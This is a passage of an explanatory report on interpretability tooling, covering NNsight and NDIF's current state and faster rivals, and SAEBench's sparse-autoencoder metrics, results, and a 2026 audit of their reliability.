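The paper does not list individual contributions, so Marks's share of the work is not on record. He was an early user of NNsight. When he and Mueller released dictionary_learning in 2023, he described NNsight as a project by Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and others in Bau's lab. NDIF's current staff list includes Fiotto-Kaufman but not Marks.

In *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, Marks recommended NNsight only to people who could put up with occasional bugs and memory leaks, but he was "overall very excited" about it. He hoped researchers could one day try an experiment on Pythia-70M, move it to the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and then send the same code to Anthropic to run on Claude.

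The first two steps work, with newer Llama models in place of LLaMA-2. The third isn't possible through NDIF, which hosts only open-weight models. NDIF's *The Fabric* lists Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as services that show users the inputs and outputs but none of the computation between them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer access to that computation without revealing its model's weights, because researchers would send their experiments to the model, and they encourage companies to do so.

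### What has changed since the paper

According to its guide for AI coding agents, NNsight now extracts the code inside the `with` block and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model, instead of building the published graph. This change seems to date from version 0.5. When the code accesses a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model has computed it. Hooks pass the values between the model and the thread.

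This makes experiments easier to write, because the code handles real activations instead of stand-ins. A researcher can print one halfway through a run, or use an ordinary `if` statement to change a layer only when an earlier activation is large. But the code must now access layers in the order in which the model runs them. Code that accesses layer 5 and then layer 2 will hang or fail, because the model has already passed layer 2. NNsight also skips any code in the block that comes after an open-ended loop over generated tokens, and gives only a warning.

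The change also weakens the paper's safety argument. NDIF could check a graph against a list of approved operations, but that doesn't show it can safely run ordinary Python code from many users on one model.

NNsight 0.8.4 came out in November 2026. The examples on its package page still use `trace`, `.save()` and `remote=True`, as the paper's code does, but some details have changed. In the older guide, the output of a GPT-2 layer is a tuple whose first item, `output[0]`, holds the activations for every prompt. In the current examples, the output is the activations themselves, so the old code would select only the first prompt's activations, possibly without an error message.

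### Models and users in 2026

NDIF is free for research. The US National Science Foundation funds it, and it runs on the Delta cluster at the University of Illinois. Users of the cluster need an American affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can install NNsight on their own hardware. People who don't write code can run some experiments in a web app called Workbench.

In about mid-2026, NDIF's home page listed the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", which presumably means already loaded. Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 were "warm". All four are far larger than Pythia-70M. Another NDIF page shows gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell, and researchers can ask for other models on demand. The service has made big models much easier to study, but its main list lags behind the newest ones. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024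 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025.

NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used NNsight or the remote service. The total doesn't separate the two, so many of the papers could have used NNsight only on local machines. dictionary_learning is built on NNsight, as is a version of pyvene made by pyvene's developer, and the ARENA course for AI safety researchers includes an NNsight tutorial.

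### Faster rivals

Speed has become a more serious complaint as researchers use larger models and longer outputs. NNsight usually runs models through Hugging Face Transformers, a standard library that is easy to modify but slow at generating text. Companies that serve models to many users often prefer faster software such as vLLM, which keeps the graphics cards busy by batching requests from different users.

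In April 2026, a team released vLLM-Lens, a plugin for reading and changing activations inside vLLM. The team timed several tools on 1,000 answers from OPT-30B, saving one layer's activations for every token. The plugin was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers and 10.6 times as fast as NNsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM. NNsight's vLLM mode was therefore slower than plain Transformers on this test, even though vLLM was meant to improve on Transformers.

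NNsight's developers had already been working on the problem. According to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), they rebuilt vLLM support in December 2025 so that it could split a model's layers across several GPUs. When the vLLM-Lens team tested an unreleased NNsight update, it was as fast as their plugin on one GPU but still took 1.9 times as long on four.

The vLLM-Lens team had tuned their plugin on the same cluster they used for the tests, which may have helped it, and they didn't test NDIF. Tuning is less likely to explain the difference they found in multi-machine support. Their plugin could spread a model over several machines, and it ran a set of lie-detection probes on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. NNsight's vLLM mode ran out of memory in their multi-machine tests, even with small models.

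Another fast alternative is interp-engine from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. It also uses vLLM by default. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, reported that it had more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about 7 times the speed on one interpretability task. He didn't compare it with NNsight by name, so these figures are relevant to NNsight only when NNsight runs on Transformers.

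Both faster tools give access to less of a model than NNsight does. At its release, vLLM-Lens could read and change only the residual stream, and interp-engine gives access to 34 standard points in a model. NNsight can reach any part of any PyTorch network, including its gradients, which the circuit-finding method in "Sparse Feature Circuits" needs. In these tests, the faster tools were the better choice for running a simple probe over thousands of long answers. Both sets of tests predate NNsight 0.8.4, so the speed gap may have narrowed since.

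## SAEBench: what it measures, what it found and how reliable it is

By the time Karvonen and colleagues announced SAEBench in December 2024, researchers had proposed many new kinds of SAE. They usually argued for a new design by showing that it reconstructed activations better than older ones at the same L0. That is weak evidence that an SAE is useful, because training can improve both reconstruction and L0 while making the latents harder to understand.

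SAEs can have a problem that David Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for pigs and another for mammals. Both should activate on text about a pig, but the SAE can add the mammal direction to the pig latent and leave the mammal latent off. The reconstruction stays the same and L0 falls by one, so training favours the change even though the mammal latent no longer activates on text about pigs. Similarly, a latent for words beginning with S might activate on 95% of them and skip an arbitrary 5%.

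An SAE can also reconstruct activations well using mostly the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much rarer than others. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE found 43% of the directions and the other three found only 7–9%.

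### The eight metrics

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict where it activates |
| Sparse probing | How well a probe can detect a concept using only one, two or five latents |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about Paris, such as its country, without altering its language |
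| Feature absorption | How much of a concept has moved from its main latents into others, tested on the first letters of words |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but leaves other knowledge intact |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents stops a probe from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating one concept's latents harms the probe for that concept and no others |

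Running the whole suite takes about 110 minutes per SAE on one RTX 3090 graphics card, after two and a half hours of setup. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the results into one number, because the scores differ in scale and amount of noise.

### How SCR and TPP work

SCR and TPP automate SHIFT, in which a person chose which latents to ablate. Marks, with Karvonen, Rager and Nanda, also wrote the November 2024 paper that describes TPP in full.

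SCR works as follows:

1. As in SHIFT, train a linear probe to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses.
2. Train another probe to recognise gender, and use it to find the latents that contribute most to the gender signal.
3. Ablate those latents and test the profession probe, without retraining it, on a balanced set of men and women.

The score is

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − biased accuracy)

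where the oracle is a probe trained directly on the intended concept. Say the biased probe is right 60% of the time on the balanced set, ablation raises this to 74%, and the oracle reaches 95%. The score is (0.74 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.40, so the ablation recovered 40% of the accuracy lost to the cue. If the ablated latents also carried information about profession, accuracy could fall and the score would be negative.

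The benchmark uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. For the products, the misleading cue is whether the review is positive or negative.

SCR leaves out SHIFT's retraining step, which can greatly lower the score. On SCR's scale, SHIFT's accuracies in Gemma-2-2B would score 0.30 before retraining and 1.00 after it. A low SCR score therefore doesn't mean that a cue is impossible to remove. Unlike SHIFT, SCR also needs gender labels to choose the latents, so it tests the SAE but not whether a person would notice the problem.

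TPP needs no misleading cue, so it works with any data set that sorts text into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions and five product categories. For each class, it trains a probe that answers yes or no, finds the latents that contribute most to a "yes", and ablates them. It then measures how much accuracy every probe loses:

TPP = mean drop for the targeted class − mean drop for the other classes

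If ablating the "attorney" latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy from 95% to 75%, and the other probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, the attorney class contributes 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17 to the TPP score. The formula printed in the SAEBench paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would give good SAEs negative scores. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which uses the benchmark, defines TPP by drops in accuracy, as this example does.

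Both metrics set latents to zero because this is a demanding test. Zeroing a few latents removes a concept completely only if they contain all of it, whereas pushing them to extreme values can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others.

### What the benchmark found

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They compared seven types, including p-annealing, which Marks had helped invent, at three sizes from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They trained each SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with target L0s from 20 to 640.

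Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested groups of latents, led on five of the eight metrics when L0 was between 40 and 200: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by 30–40% on SCR and absorption, but the project's website describes them as only "near best" on sparse probing. They recovered slightly less of the model's loss than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so they would have ranked lower on reconstruction alone.

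p-annealing also did better on some metrics than on others. It was second to last on loss recovered at low L0, ahead of only the standard SAE, but it consistently beat Gated SAEs on absorption.

Larger SAEs reconstructed activations better, and their latents were easier to describe. But most types became worse at keeping concepts separate. Their SCR scores usually fell as they grew from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of Matryoshka SAEs generally rose. The team suggests that in a larger SAE, a general latent splits into many narrow ones, so a fixed number of latents captures less of a concept. Matryoshka SAEs would avoid this because their smallest groups of latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, which keeps some latents general.

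Most types still got worse with size when the team ablated between 5 and 500 latents, a check on whether larger SAEs scored lower because ablating 20 latents changes a smaller fraction of them. The standard SAE was an exception. It improved on SCR as it grew, though from the lowest score of any type. Scores for SCR, TPP and absorption also fell with size in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, which has up to a million latents per SAE.

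Matryoshka SAEs' lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model may represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. If so, SCR is a poor choice for the tiny models that students can most easily run.

### An audit by one of the authors

Chanin, who worked on SAEBench's absorption metric, audited the benchmark in May 2026. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) covers automated interpretability, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes. Sae-probes is a larger version of sparse probing, with 113 classification tasks instead of 35, and was added to SAEBench after publication.

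Chanin scored a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents five times, changing only the random seed. With 50 latents ablated, the standard deviation of the TPP scores was 23% of their mean. On three other SAEs, this ratio was between 5.7% and 18%. It was 0.5% for automated interpretability and about 0.2% for sae-probes.

Chanin calculates that the scores of two SAEs, each evaluated once, must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable. For TPP with 20 latents, that is about 0.06, which is more than this SAE's score of 0.045.

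Nobody knows the correct latents for a real language model, so Chanin compared scores with the truth using artificial data from an earlier project, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). *SynthSAEBench* builds activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Some directions tend to occur together, and many can appear only when a more general one is present, as "dog" requires "animal".

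Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and measured their true quality by how closely their directions matched the real ones. He also built a perfect SAE from the real directions. SCR with 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, SCR's rank correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Ordinary sparse probing correlated much better with true quality, at between 0.48 and 0.87 for most concepts the SAEs could represent.

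SCR probably fails because it ablates the same number of latents in every SAE. A perfect SAE may represent a concept with only one or two latents, so ablating 10 also removes others that the probe needs, and ablating 500 does far more damage. A worse SAE that spreads the concept over many latents would lose less. The audit doesn't test this explanation.

Chanin also scored four SAEs repeatedly while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP scores fell for all four, although the SAEs should have improved with training.

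The table combines the results from the three tests. The training column shows how many of the four SAEs scored worse as they trained.

| Metric and latents ablated | Variation between reruns (%) | Correlation with true quality | Fell during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 10 | 4.4 | 0.65 | 2 |
| SCR, 20 | 3.2 | Positive | At least 2 |
| SCR, 500 | 6.2 | −0.64 | 4 |
| TPP, 10 | 39 | −0.03 | 0 |
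| TPP, 20 | 36 | – | 1 |
| TPP, 500 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 4 |

TPP's correlation of 0.60 is weaker evidence for the metric than it seems. The correlation was higher, at 0.71, for concepts that the SAEs had no latents for, where the score should have been uninformative.

Finally, Chanin trained four very similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably separated the versions. Four of these were basic statistics such as reconstruction error, which SAEBench was meant to help researchers look beyond. The others were two settings of sae-probes and one of RAVEL's scores. Nobody knows which version was really best, so some metrics may have shown no difference because there was little difference to measure. Even so, when a researcher tunes an SAE, small gains on most SAEBench scores are probably noise.

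### Should researchers drop SCR and TPP?

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. Some of his strongest evidence comes from ablating 500 latents, which Karvonen and colleagues had already warned against. They based their main results on 20 latents, a number a person could inspect by hand, and reported that the ranking of SAE types was similar from 5 to 50 latents but did not hold at 500.

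But the audit also found faults in the metrics at 10 latents, well within the recommended range. At 20, SCR is more reliable than TPP because it varies little between reruns and tracks true quality on the artificial data. Its score still fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs. TPP at 20 latents rose for three of the four SAEs, but it was too noisy on the Gemma SAEs for a single run to be very informative.

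Dropping SCR and TPP would also make some broken SAEs harder to detect. In another check, Chanin shuffled an SAE's directions, so that each latent activated at the right times but was paired with the wrong direction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability gave almost the same scores as before, because they never use the directions. The SCR score fell from 0.21 to about zero, and the TPP and RAVEL scores also fell sharply. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL would be the only one of the six audited metrics that detects this fault, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL is built for Gemma-2-2B.

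The main finding about Matryoshka SAEs probably holds. Their 30–40% lead on SCR is much larger than the variation between reruns, and they also did well on RAVEL and absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs matched the real directions best on artificial data, despite reconstructing it poorly. That result is only supporting evidence, because the artificial data contains the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs are designed to learn.

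The other SAEBench authors don't seem to have replied publicly to the audit. Researchers still use the disputed metrics. For example, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, from November 2026, reports both SCR and TPP.

### How others use and extend SAEBench

Chanin criticises SAEBench but calls it the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues used its sparse probing and RAVEL tests on SAEs they had trained with dictionary_learning.

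Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intend SynthSAEBench to complement SAEBench. A researcher can train an SAE on its artificial data in 15–20 minutes on an H100 graphics card, find out why it fails, and then test promising designs on a real model. But the data represents every concept as a single direction, which real models may not do, so good results show only that an SAE works when concepts are represented that way.

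*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a paper by other researchers, found that choices in the scoring procedure for automated interpretability affected the results more than the type of SAE did. The most stable method was detection, in which a language model predicts which texts activate a latent. SAEBench uses this method, so its scores should be more stable than some others, but researchers still can't safely compare scores from different procedures.

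### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so the best SAE in a test may still be worse than a simpler tool. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several tasks. On RAVEL, a method trained directly for the task scored 0.87, while the Gemma Scope SAEs in Chanin's audit scored about 0.70.

Chanin summarises several other negative results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues, including Nanda, found that probes built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression. This held even when data was scarce, labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data, where SAEs might have been expected to help. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-related probing task and said it was giving SAE research lower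 priority.

The evidence on steering (changing activations to influence what a model writes) is more contested. AxBench (2025) found that prompting and simple averages of activations worked better than SAEs. According to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page by one of AxBench's authors, a later paper called *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* replied to AxBench.

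The same gap in probing appears on artificial data. In SynthSAEBench, the best SAE's latents detected known concepts with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression. The regression had labels for every concept, while the SAEs had none. If a researcher has labelled examples of a concept, an ordinary probe is usually the better choice. These comparisons are much less informative about finding a cue that nobody thought to label, which was the purpose of SHIFT.

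A more basic doubt is whether SAE training finds meaningful latents at all. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions that stayed partly random. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160. The encoder determines when each latent activates.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
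| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, its random baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and neither baseline matched the trained SAE on both tests. Across all the paper's experiments, trained SAEs had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

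The strongest baseline is also only partly random. Its directions could change during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept, compared with about 0.02 typically for two random directions, so the baseline could learn a lot. The small gaps are still a problem for the benchmarks, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of SAEs themselves.

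Automated interpretability can also be a weak test when the language model is randomised instead of the SAE. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs got similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on trained and random models. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this with Pythia-1B, the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretability but much higher on sparse probing and SCR. The random model scored higher on TPP, but the team warns that TPP scores aren't comparable across the two models because the random model's probes were much less accurate to begin with.
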